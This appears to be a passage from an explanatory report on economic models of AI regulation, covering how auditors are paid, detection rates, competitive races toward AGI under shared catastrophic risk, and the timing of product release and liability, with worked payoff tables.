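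A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a caught firm to do the work it had skipped. If that takes as long as the firm saved by skipping it, the firm ends up level with a safe rival, no matter when the auditor catches it. This would justify the even chance in the model. But the firm would be no worse off for having skipped the work, so the regulator would need to add some further delay as a deterrent. The remedy also assumes that a firm can do safety work afterwards, which may not be true of tests that it should have run before training or using a system.

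Detection rates usually build up over several inspections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is then 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits. To reach the detection rate of 0.6 that Bova et al. use, a government would need three such audits, and at φ = 0.5 all of them would have to fall in the first half of the race. Yearly audits would suffice only if safe development took at least six years. If it took two years, audits would have to happen every four months, and if it took six months, every month. These figures also assume that the audits are independent, but a shortcut that escapes one audit may escape the next for the same reason.

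A later model by the same researchers does include delay, though it concerns dangerous capabilities, not shortcuts. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) ranks tests by the severity of the danger they can reveal. In its illustration, the danger of AI systems rises by one point per period on a scale from 0 to 10, and evaluators want to know when it passes 5. With sensitive tests, they notice after half a period on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take one and a half periods and have a nearly 10 percent chance of never noticing. If there are also fewer of the weaker tests above a danger level of 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder ones, the chance of never noticing rises to 40 percent.

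Bova and colleagues expect competition to make this worse. Companies that hurry to release a system give testers little time, and spending on new tests falls as the rewards for speed grow. Tests for the most severe dangers are affected most. If the same is true of audits for shortcuts, a shorter race would lower the detection rate as well as bring the deadline nearer. The figures above treat the detection rate and the deadline as separate, so they would understate the problem.

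### Why paying auditors for catches fails

Rivals may notice a shortcut first, but Bova et al. assign detection to private auditors, whom a government licenses and AI companies must use. A careful auditor invests in good tools and skilled staff, catches 60 percent of unsafe firms, and loses 1 for each firm it audits. A careless one catches none but breaks even. The government cannot tell them apart, so a flat payment to all auditors would give none of them a reason to be careful.

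Firms, however, can see how careful their auditor is before they decide what to do. They may be always safe, always unsafe, or *conditional*, meaning safe only under a careful auditor. In the dilemma zone, the conditional strategy is natural for a firm that understands its position.

Bova et al. compare two payment schemes, which the journal version calls adversarial and vigilant incentives. Under the first, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe firm that an auditor catches. Under the second, it pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe firm. With a payment of 1.2, the auditors' payoffs work out as follows:

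| Auditor's payoff | Firms always safe | Firms always unsafe | Firms conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, careful auditor | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, careless auditor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid unless it misses, careful auditor | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Paid unless it misses, careless auditor | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays auditors for catching unsafe firms, and careful auditing makes conditional firms behave safely. The auditor then has all the costs of careful work but nobody to catch, so it does better by cutting its costs, and the firms go back to taking shortcuts. Bova et al. compare this result to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis, which gave a false impression of safety while new risks built up.

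Their numerical example makes the bounty look slightly worse than it is, because it uses a bounty of 1.2. As the second column of the table shows, that would not cover the cost of careful auditing even if every firm were unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it, and auditors would start to invest. But conditional firms would still become safe in response and the auditors would lose their income, so a bigger bounty does not solve the problem.

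The second scheme works because it rewards auditors for deterring shortcuts. A careful auditor of conditional firms keeps its payment because those firms take no shortcuts for it to miss, while a careless one lets them take shortcuts and has to give the payment back. The payment only needs to exceed the extra cost of careful work, so 1.2 is enough. The scheme doesn't keep all auditors careful all the time. If firms become safe out of habit, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and some firms return to shortcuts until careful auditing earns more again.

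Mixing the two schemes is risky. Bova et al. find that the system still works if a tenth of the payment is a bounty but fails if a fifth is. This is apparently because, against conditional firms, only the part of the payment that is not a bounty rewards careful work. That part is 1.08 with a tenth as bounty, just above the cost of 1, but falls to 0.96 with a fifth. A larger total payment should therefore allow a larger bounty.

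Economists had found similar results in *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to pay for a check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) explains that in the standard version, a heavier penalty for offenders makes inspectors check less often, while the amount of rule-breaking depends only on the inspectors' payoffs. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) studied a version in which the inspector moves first, as the auditors do here, and found that stronger rewards for enforcing the law led to more offences. This is probably because an inspector who earns money from catching offenders has little reason to deter them.

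Some evidence also comes from a real audit market. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. According to 3ie, which publishes evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants moved to a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year it added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

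A fixed fee combined with rechecking is close to the scheme that Bova et al. recommend, so the result is encouraging. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the fee, the random assignment or the rechecks. A second inspector can also remeasure the emissions from a chimney, while AI audits may not be repeatable in the same way.

### What the payment scheme requires of the government

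The government can take back a payment only if it learns that the auditor missed something. In the payoffs above, it always does. Suppose it discovers only a fraction v of the misses. A careless auditor of conditional firms then keeps its payment the rest of the time, so an auditor earns more by being careful only if the payment times v exceeds the extra cost of 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than five out of six misses.

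If officials could detect a shortcut only when it caused a disaster, v would equal the probability of disaster. At a probability of 0.6, the payment would have to rise from 1.2 to at least 1.67, and at 0.05 it would have to be at least 20. Both minimums are calculated from the published payoffs. The scheme is therefore cheap only if officials can find shortcuts before they do harm. Bova et al. acknowledge that the government would have to monitor AI companies independently, and they regard private auditing as a complement to this monitoring. How much officials can find out depends largely on what companies must report to them.

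An auditor's detection rate also depends on its access. A shortcut is often a test that a company didn't run or a warning that its managers overruled, and the finished product may show no sign of either. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, therefore calls for auditors to have secure access to non-public information, including how a company uses its systems internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Its lowest proposed level of assurance, which involves some outside testing but limited access, resembles the external evaluations that AI companies undergo now (Fortune, 2026). Such testing may catch a dangerous product but is less likely to reveal that a company skipped part of its safety work.

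A company could also try to win over the auditor. On the model's scale, an undetected shortcut against a safe rival is worth 10 a round to a firm in the worked example, about eight times the auditor's payment. Bova et al. warn that with a large enough prize, companies could outbid anything the government offers, and that captured auditors might be worse than none because they would reassure everyone else. They hope that a market with many auditors would be harder to capture than a single agency. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that it would also matter who chooses the auditor. In the first version of their proposal, private regulators compete for AI companies to choose them. This is close to the arrangement that produced the false pollution reports in Gujarat.

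### When slowing firms down does harm

A regulator is *overregulating* when it slows firms in the innovation zone, where shortcuts leave them all better off. Bova et al. find that a detection rate of about 0.6 strikes the best balance at φ = 0.5, because firms then become safe at roughly the level of risk where safety starts to benefit them all.

One detection rate can suit every speed advantage because (1 − p_r)s is always 1 at the point where safety and shortcuts are equally good for the firms as a group, so s drops out of the condition for imitation. That detection rate is 0.61 at φ = 0.5. It would be 0.73 if caught firms only had to return to the safe speed and 0.45 if they had to stop. A government that detects shortcuts easily can therefore be lenient with the firms it catches. If it is harsh as well, it will deter too much. At φ = 0.5 and s = 1.5, a detection rate above about 0.73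 would make firms give up shortcuts that carried no risk.

A government is unlikely to know its detection rate this precisely. If deterrence works, there will be few incidents from which to estimate the rate, and standards may tighten as smaller lapses become more noticeable. Bova et al. still advise governments to aim for the highest rate possible, because faults in new technology are hard to detect, and to reduce the penalty if the rate turns out to be very high.

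Bova et al. also compare private auditors with a government agency that has the same detection rate of 0.6. The agency is better at preventing shortcuts. It never becomes careless, and it eliminates the dilemma zone. But it also catches and slows firms when the risk is low, which greatly reduces welfare. Private auditors do less of this because they lose their payments and stop investing where they cannot deter firms. Bova et al. regard this as a useful failsafe for a government that does not know how dangerous the technology is.

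This conclusion depends heavily on how they measure welfare. Their search for the best detection rate gives equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every disaster probability from 0 to 1. By the formulas for the zones, 60 percent of these combinations lie where shortcuts benefit the firms and only 27 percent lie in the dilemma zone, so the sample contains more than twice as many chances to overregulate as to help. In an example about large language models, which they call purely illustrative, they assume a disaster probability of around 50 percent and a speed advantage of around 4, and conclude that auditing would mostly do harm. Under the model's assumptions, going four times as fast is worth an even chance of disaster. Few governments would agree, and the result follows only because the model assigns such a high value to speed and includes only the firms' losses. The draft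 adds that if faster development is also riskier, far more of the plausible cases fall in the dilemma zone.

Bova et al. relax the assumption about losses in two ways. First, they let a disaster hit every firm in the market. This enlarges the dilemma zone but also makes shortcuts easier for auditors to deter, so auditing is much more likely to be worthwhile. Second, they add harm to the public. When that harm reaches about 20 percent of society's benefit from getting the technology as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare significantly more. Once the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates become justifiable.

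As Bova and colleagues note in the draft, however, external harm changes how the result is judged but not what the firms do. This is a problem for the failsafe, because auditors give up wherever they can't deter firms, including in some cases where shortcuts do harm. If the public loses ten times as much as the firm, for example, a 5 percent risk is too high for society. But at s = 1.5, φ = 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.6, firms would still take shortcuts, because deterring them would require a detection rate of about 0.72. Their auditors would lose money and stop looking. A government agency would at least keep catching 60 percent of unsafe firms, so what Bova et al. count as overregulation would be a benefit in this case.

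Most of Bova et al.'s results assume 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the number of auditors to ten makes no difference, but cutting the number of companies to ten weakens the effect of auditing. With fewer companies, careful auditors become more common where the risk is low and less common in the dilemma zone, where they would do the most good. This happens because a simulated firm that earns 10 a round less than another copies it only 55 percent of the time, and in a small group chance often outweighs such a weak tendency. Bova et al. conclude that auditing alone may not be enough to protect society from the risks of large companies' systems. Real companies may respond to incentives more reliably than the simulated ones do. But fewer than ten companies are at the frontier of AI, and a single one that misjudges its chances of escaping detection could do the damage that auditors are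 meant to prevent.

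## When one firm's disaster hits every firm

In most of the results so far, a disaster harms only the firm that took the shortcut. If a disaster at one firm would ruin all of them, a firm can't protect itself by being careful or by staying out of the race. This could make firms more careful, or more reckless because they face much of the danger whatever they do.

### Joining a race that everyone would rather avoid

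The following figures are illustrative. Alder and Birch would each lose 100 in a disaster, and the prize is worth 20. If only one races, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If both race, it is 35 percent, and each has an even chance of winning the prize if there is no disaster.

| Alder's average payoff | Birch stays out | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays out | 0 | −30 |
| Alder races | −16 | −28.5 |

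If Birch races and Alder stays out, Alder loses 30 on average. If Alder races too, its expected loss from a disaster rises to 35, but its chance at the prize is worth 6.5, so its net loss is 28.5. Alder therefore races, although both firms would get 0 if neither did. If a disaster hurt only the firm that caused it, Alder could stay out and get 0 whatever Birch did.

Neither firm would race alone, because a lone racer gets −16. The game is therefore a coordination problem, and Alder does better by racing only if it thinks Birch is more than 91 percent likely to race.

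The size of Alder's loss from a disaster affects its decision only to the extent that joining changes the risk. If the chance stayed at 30 percent when Alder joined, its expected loss would be the same either way, and even a far worse disaster would not keep it out. The losses cancel in a similar way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy their systems. But in this example, joining adds five percentage points to the risk, so Alder would stay out if its loss from a disaster were more than 130.

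### How more firms shift money from safety to speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this problem for a whole industry of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the *conditional risk*, the chance that AGI ends in disaster once somebody has built it. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the conditional risk rises.

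In the model, firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also affect firms outside the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

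Let B be the prize for reaching AGI first, D the loss to each firm from a disaster, and d the risk of disaster if a firm reaches AGI. Compared with nobody reaching AGI, reaching it is worth (1 − d)B − dD to the winner, which is negative once d is above B/(B + D). But compared with a rival reaching it at the same risk, it is worth (1 − d)B, which is positive unless disaster is certain. If the prize is 20 and the loss is 100, a firm would prefer that nobody reach AGI once the risk is above about 17 percent, but even at 50 percent it would rather reach AGI itself than have a rival do so.

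A small game illustrates both results. Unlike the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it leaves out how long development takes. N firms split a fixed pool of money equally, and each spends a fraction x of its share on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to x², and the conditional risk equals the winner's x.

If one firm raises its x slightly, its better odds are worth 2(N − 1)(1 − x)B/(N²x) per unit of x. The extra risk costs it (B + D)/N per unit, because its own carelessness matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

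x/(1 − x) = 2B(N − 1)/(N(B + D)).

With B = 20 and D = 100, this gives:

| Number of firms | Share of money spent on speed (equal to the conditional risk) | Value to the winner of reaching AGI, compared with nobody reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 18% | −1.8 |
| 5 | 21% | −5.3 |
| 10 | 23% | −7.7 |

The critical size here is between two and three firms, but it depends heavily on how much speed determines who wins. If the chance of winning were proportional to x instead of x², the value of reaching AGI would stay positive no matter how many firms there were.

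Unlike in Han and colleagues' short race, a bigger prize makes these firms less safe, because each firm also loses D in a disaster, and D does not grow with the prize.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan calculates the size of each incentive in a scenario with three labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of the later stages.

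A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. Each lab's payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (pB + E).

H is the industry's total hazard over the period, so e^(−H) is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. The lab arrives after T months and discounts the future at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. E is what its business will be worth even if it doesn't win the prize B, and p is its chance of winning. In the scenario, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

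Suppose one of three labs arrives a month sooner. It gains 0.25 percent of its payoff from the shorter wait and another 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. Let V be the hazard added if all three labs arrive a month sooner, so that one lab adds V/3. Each lab therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 percent, which makes V about 8.3 percent. If a common rule moved all the labs together, their odds of winning would not change, and they would stop speeding up when V reached 0.25 percent.

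So a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if V, the hazard saved when all the labs wait, is at least 8.3 percent. Gan divides this figure into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the harm to other labs that each lab ignores, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. Removing one incentive at a time gives these outcomes:

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
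|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete but count the harm to one another | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs ignore that harm but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much the contest contributes to the gap between racing and a common rule depends on which incentive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs already count the harm to one another, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize.

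Gan calculates the 7.5 from an assumption, rather than a measurement, that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability. The calculation then attributes to competition whatever discounting and ignored harm cannot explain. If real labs moved that fast because they underestimated the danger, the same method would wrongly attribute their speed to competition.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the 8.3 percent falls to 1.7 percent and the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the labs would race at this speed or faster even without a contest, because of discounting and the harm they ignore.

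In this scenario, first-mover rewards and short timelines both push labs toward safety shortcuts. Cutting the prize's share of the industry's total value from a half to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. With the effect of a head start held fixed, labs spend 33 percent of their computing power on capability when a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50 percent when it lasts 18, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when it lasts 12.

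The timeline works differently here than in Han and colleagues' model, where a short race left no time to respond to a rival's shortcut. Gan assumes that the total danger at full speed is the same however long the takeoff lasts, so a shorter takeoff has more danger in each month. A lab that slows down then spends more time exposed to this higher monthly danger, which cancels part of what it gains from extra safety research. This effect would be weaker if a shorter takeoff also involved less total danger.

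### When more competitors make the race safer

In Gan's scenario, as in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make catastrophe more likely. The chance is 6 percent with one lab, 53 percent with two, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. But Polborn, who also co-wrote the AGI paper, had found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the race safer.

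In Polborn's model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. A looser system is stronger in the competition, but somewhere there is an unknown limit, and if any firm exceeds it, every firm is destroyed. Firm i's payoff is

(1 − F) · B · xᵢᵃ/(x₁ᵃ + … + x_Nᵃ) − F,

where xᵢ is how loose its restraints are, F is the chance that the loosest firm has exceeded the limit, and a is how decisive strength is. The loss from a catastrophe is set at 1, so a prize of 0.1 means that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

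A firm that is stricter about safety than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so in equilibrium all firms are equally loose. How loose they are depends only on the firm that values winning most. If Birch values winning at 0.1 and Alder values it at 0.01, Alder will still take the same risks as Birch.

Polborn compares this with the atomic bomb. Some feared that a bomb might ignite the ocean, and Arthur Compton, a leader of the US project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the end of mankind. For someone who held that view, the prize would be worth 0. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance of such a disaster was no more than about three in a million.

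The next table uses a prize of 0.1 and Polborn's example in which the chance of catastrophe rises in a straight line as restraints loosen. It gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from the payoffs above. (No restraint at all is always an equilibrium too.)

| Number of firms | Strength matters somewhat (a = 3) | Strength is very decisive (a = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
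| 3 | 6% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 3% | 34% |

At a = 30, a firm with restraints 5 percent looser than its rival's is more than four times as likely as that rival to win. Two firms competing under these conditions accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of what each stands to lose. Each firm's expected payoff is about −0.39, compared with about 0.05 if both avoided the risk.

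Risk falls less between two firms and ten than Polborn's published formula implies. The formula gives a risk of 21 percent for ten firms at a = 30, but it only rules out gains from small changes in strategy. At 21 percent, one firm would gain by loosening its restraints by a tenth, so there is no equilibrium until the risk is much higher.

The models disagree about the effect of the number of firms mainly because they make different assumptions about losers. In the small game above, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause the disaster. A firm with nine rivals will probably not win, so its carelessness will probably not matter, and it spends less on safety. In Polborn's model, a careless firm can destroy everyone whether it wins or not. The danger from its carelessness doesn't shrink as rivals join, but a small increase in strength becomes less likely to win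 it the prize.

Gan's result depends on a similar assumption. In the main version, the hazard from each lab shrinks as more labs join, so total hazard stays the same at any given pace. If each lab's hazard is fixed, competitive pressure peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

For AI, much depends on whether a company that is behind can still build something that endangers everyone. Companies use and sell powerful systems long before anyone has won, which supports Polborn's assumption for firms close to the frontier. The assumption is less plausible for firms far behind. In all of these examples, a company's first rival increases the risk more than any later rival does.

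They also all leave out the chance to learn from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this chance can make firms wait too long.

### What a government could change

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, and all the firms may end up better off. But Gan finds that among N labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize B is more than N(N − 2) times E, the value of the business each lab would have anyway. With two labs this is always true, but with four the prize must be more than eight times E.

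A large slowdown by one lab helps more, but not enough. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. When the rule binds all three labs, the chance is 6 percent. Without enforcement the rule would not last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

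Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has only a modest effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If the labs also kept a common pace, it would be 4 percent. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

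Limits on resources such as computing power can backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on conditional risk reverses at the critical market size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend more on safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power would then delay AGI but make it more likely to end in disaster. Above that size, a cap would delay AGI and make it safer. To decide whether a cap would help, a government would need to know whether the market was above or below the critical size, which depends on the same uncertain estimates of the prize and the danger.

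Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. One objection is that this would protect the companies already in front. A few firms control much of the data and computing power, and customers find it costly to switch. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports Adam Thierer's observation that such firms often write the regulations they benefit from. Consolidation might also do less for safety than these models imply. *Should there be just one western AGI project* warns that merging the West's AGI projects may reduce racing less than it first seems. The merged project could, for example, still be racing against projects in other countries.

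Bueno de Mesquita offers a kinder explanation for companies' calls for regulation: common rules would ease the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. Companies with either motive can make the same public statements, but they should prefer different rules. A company that wants protection from newcomers would favour licences and fixed costs that small firms can't afford, while one that wants relief from the race would accept limits on the leading firms, including itself.

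A government could also enter the race with a cautious project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this improves welfare in some environments, because the project offers a safer route to AGI and leads private firms to take more care. This works only if the public project stays cautious when it falls behind. A public project would achieve little under Polborn's assumptions, where the danger depends on the least careful firm, so adding a more careful rival does not reduce it.

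Gan considers a more radical alternative, in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately. The contest would disappear because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's work would also speed up all the others, so the lab would face the full increase in danger. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. In practice, any delay in publishing would restore part of the contest, labs would have a reason to keep their best results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

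## When firms release a product too early

A company that has finished a system can release it immediately to win customers, or it can keep testing. Choi and colleagues model this choice over two periods and find that competition can make firms release either too early or too late.

### One firm and one test

Suppose first that Alder has no rival. Its system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns 100 in each period. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period when Alder releases it, and Alder pays L in liability, which may be much less than the harm to the public. Alder then withdraws the system, which prevents further harm.

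If Alder releases in the first period, it finds out for certain whether the system is safe. If it tests instead, it earns nothing in that period. The test catches an unsafe system with probability β and never rejects a safe one.

With L at 100 and λ at 55 percent, releasing in the first period loses Alder 10 on average (45 − 55). But it also avoids the second-period losses from flaws that a test would have missed, which average 55(1 − β). If the test catches 90 percent of flaws, Alder avoids an average loss of only 5.5 by releasing early, so it does better to test. If the test catches 70 percent, the avoided loss is 16.5, and Alder does better to release at once. Poor tests can therefore lead even a monopolist to release an untested product and learn about its flaws from public use.

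### The gain from moving first

In the next case, Alder has a rival, Birch, and both firms have perfect tests, so neither needs to release early to learn whether its system is safe. If both release in the same period, they split the profits and the liability equally. If one releases a safe system first, it keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half, after the other enters. Choi and colleagues think it might keep this lead partly because its users supply data that improve the system.

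Suppose also that the two systems have the same flaws, so that either both are safe or neither is. The payoffs over the two periods are then:

| Alder's average payoff | Birch tests first | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| First mover keeps 70 percent: Alder tests | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| First mover keeps 70 percent: Alder releases | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| First mover keeps 80 percent: Alder tests | 22.5 | 9 |
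| First mover keeps 80 percent: Alder releases | 26 | 17.5 |

At 80 percent, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 17.5 when they could have had 22.5.

If a firm that releases alone gets 70 percent of the later market, Alder and Birch have a coordination problem, in which each does better by making the same choice as the other. Choi and colleagues attribute the rushed equilibrium, in which both release now, to "fear of missing out", since a firm that tests while its rival releases will get only 30 percent of the market later. Releasing together is also less risky than releasing alone, because the firms split the liability and each firm's average first-period loss falls from 10 to 5. Testing is the better choice for Alder only if it thinks Birch is more than 80 percent likely to test.

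The gain from moving first has a simple formula. Suppose Birch tests. If its system turns out to be unsafe, it never enters the market, and Alder's later sales are the same whether or not it went first. Moving first matters only if both systems are safe, because Alder then gets k of the second-period market instead of half. The gain is therefore

δ × (chance that both are safe) × (k − 1/2),

as a share of one period's profit, where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first (1 in these examples). It is the same if Birch releases now, because Alder then gets half of the later market instead of 1 − k.

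The chance that both systems are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that each system is unsafe and ρ is the correlation between their flaws. When λ is 55 percent, this is 20 percent for unrelated flaws and 45 percent for identical ones. Similar systems make a rush more likely because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a rival that also has one. Choi and colleagues consider this important for AI because many products are built on a few underlying models.

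| First mover's share | Gain with unrelated flaws (ρ = 0) | Gain with partly shared flaws (ρ = 0.5) | Gain with identical flaws (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 13.1 | 18.0 |

If the gain is above 10, both firms release now, whatever each expects the other to do. If it is between 5 and 10, there are two equilibria, and if it is below 5, both firms test. All these figures assume perfect tests, so good tests do not prevent firms from releasing too early.

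### Waiting for a rival to go first

When tests are weaker, a firm can learn from its rival's launch. Suppose the systems again have identical flaws, there is a 60 percent chance they are unsafe, each firm's test catches 80 percent of flaws, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market.

| Alder's average payoff | Birch waits and tests | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits and tests | 9.2 | 16 |
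| Alder releases now | 4 | 10 |

Alder now does better by waiting, whether Birch waits or releases. Both firms wait and get 9.2 each, although they would get 10 each if both released. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here competition makes the firms too slow.

If Birch goes first, Alder learns whether its own system is safe and can then take 40 percent of the market without any risk. If neither goes first, each has to rely on its own test. The firms test separately, so a flaw gets past at least one of them 36 percent of the time.

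For some parameter values, one firm releases and the other waits. This does not reduce the firms' combined payoff if their products have identical flaws, because one launch reveals as much about those flaws as two would.

A firm may also wait when the two systems' flaws are unrelated, so that it learns nothing about its own system from its rival's launch. If the rival's system is more likely than not to fail, the firm has a good chance of getting the whole market later. Choi and colleagues find that firms are most likely to wait for this reason when the advantage of moving first is small.

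A firm has no reason to watch its rival if its own test is good enough, because it would trust a clean result even after the rival's system had failed. In these conditions, an early launch by one firm makes the other more eager to release.

Here, "too slow" means too slow to maximize the firms' joint profit. In the example, waiting cuts the chance that an unsafe system reaches the public from 60 percent to about 22 percent. By the model's formulas, the delay benefits society if a disaster does more than about 1.04 times as much harm as a safe system does good in one period. Choi and colleagues find more generally that if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, neither firm should release in the first period. Waiting for a rival is therefore a problem for products that can do moderate harm but a benefit for potentially catastrophic ones.

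### How the outcome changes with the risk

Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the chance of an unsafe system rises above 50 percent. They assume that the liability equals one period's profit and that both periods count equally. The boundaries, calculated from their conditions, are:

| First mover's share | Firms may release too early | Firms may wait too long | Competition makes no difference |
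|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50–55% | 55–73% | above 73% |
| 70% | 50–58% | 58–73% | above 73% |
| 80% | 50–62% | 62–73% | above 73% |
| 90% | 50–64% | 64–73% | above 73% |

As the risk rises, the first-period loss grows and the firms are less likely to end up sharing a market, so releasing first becomes less attractive than letting a rival take the risk. If the risk is above 73 percent, neither firm would release in the first period, even if they could coordinate. Below 50 percent, both release in the first period, which also maximizes their joint profit.

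The problem in each of the first two bands can arise, but only for some combinations of test quality and similarity. The bands also depend on the assumption that the firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a rush even in the middle band.

The percentages are high because the liability is low. If the liability were nine times one period's profit, two firms with identical flaws, perfect tests and a 70 percent first-mover share could rush at risks between 10 and about 13.5 percent. Below 10 percent, a firm without rivals would also release at once. Competition therefore changes the timing only when the liability is high enough, relative to the risk, to make a firm without rivals wait.

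The model also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. This is doubtful for AI if, for example, other people already have copies of the system. If the firm could not stop the harm, learning from a release would be worth much less, and so would releasing early.

### When firms cannot learn from each other

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms, each with a system that gets better and safer the longer the firm works on it, at a diminishing rate. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market. The model leaves out learning from rivals. In this model, competition can only make a firm release earlier.

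In Qi's main example, the first mover gets 70 percent. Each firm releases at time 0.38, when its system has reached about a third of its maximum quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality would be above 90 percent of the maximum. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, so most of the gap comes from competition and relatively little from ignoring the harm to others.

A larger first-mover share widens the gap, and making firms pay for the harm narrows it. Qi gives the times for a 70 percent share, and the others follow from the same formulas:

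| First mover's share | Release time if firms bear none of the harm | Release time if firms pay a tax equal to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.54 |

At a 70 percent share, the tax recovers 54 percent of the welfare society loses through early release, because the first improvements in safety matter most. It cannot recover the rest, since each firm still gains by releasing just before its rival. A third competitor would bring the untaxed release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17.

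These times are probably much too early, because Qi assumes that a firm gets the full first-mover share no matter how short its lead is. A real company is unlikely to win 70 percent of a market by launching a day before its rival.

### Making firms pay for the harm

It might seem that a firm should pay for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues show that this would make it too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit. If a safe system brings customers C for each 1 of profit, and a disaster costs society D, the right liability is

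L = D/(1 + C).

For example, if a safe system earns the firm 100 and is worth another 300 to customers, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit. It should then pay for a quarter of the harm, or 500 for a disaster that costs society 2,000.

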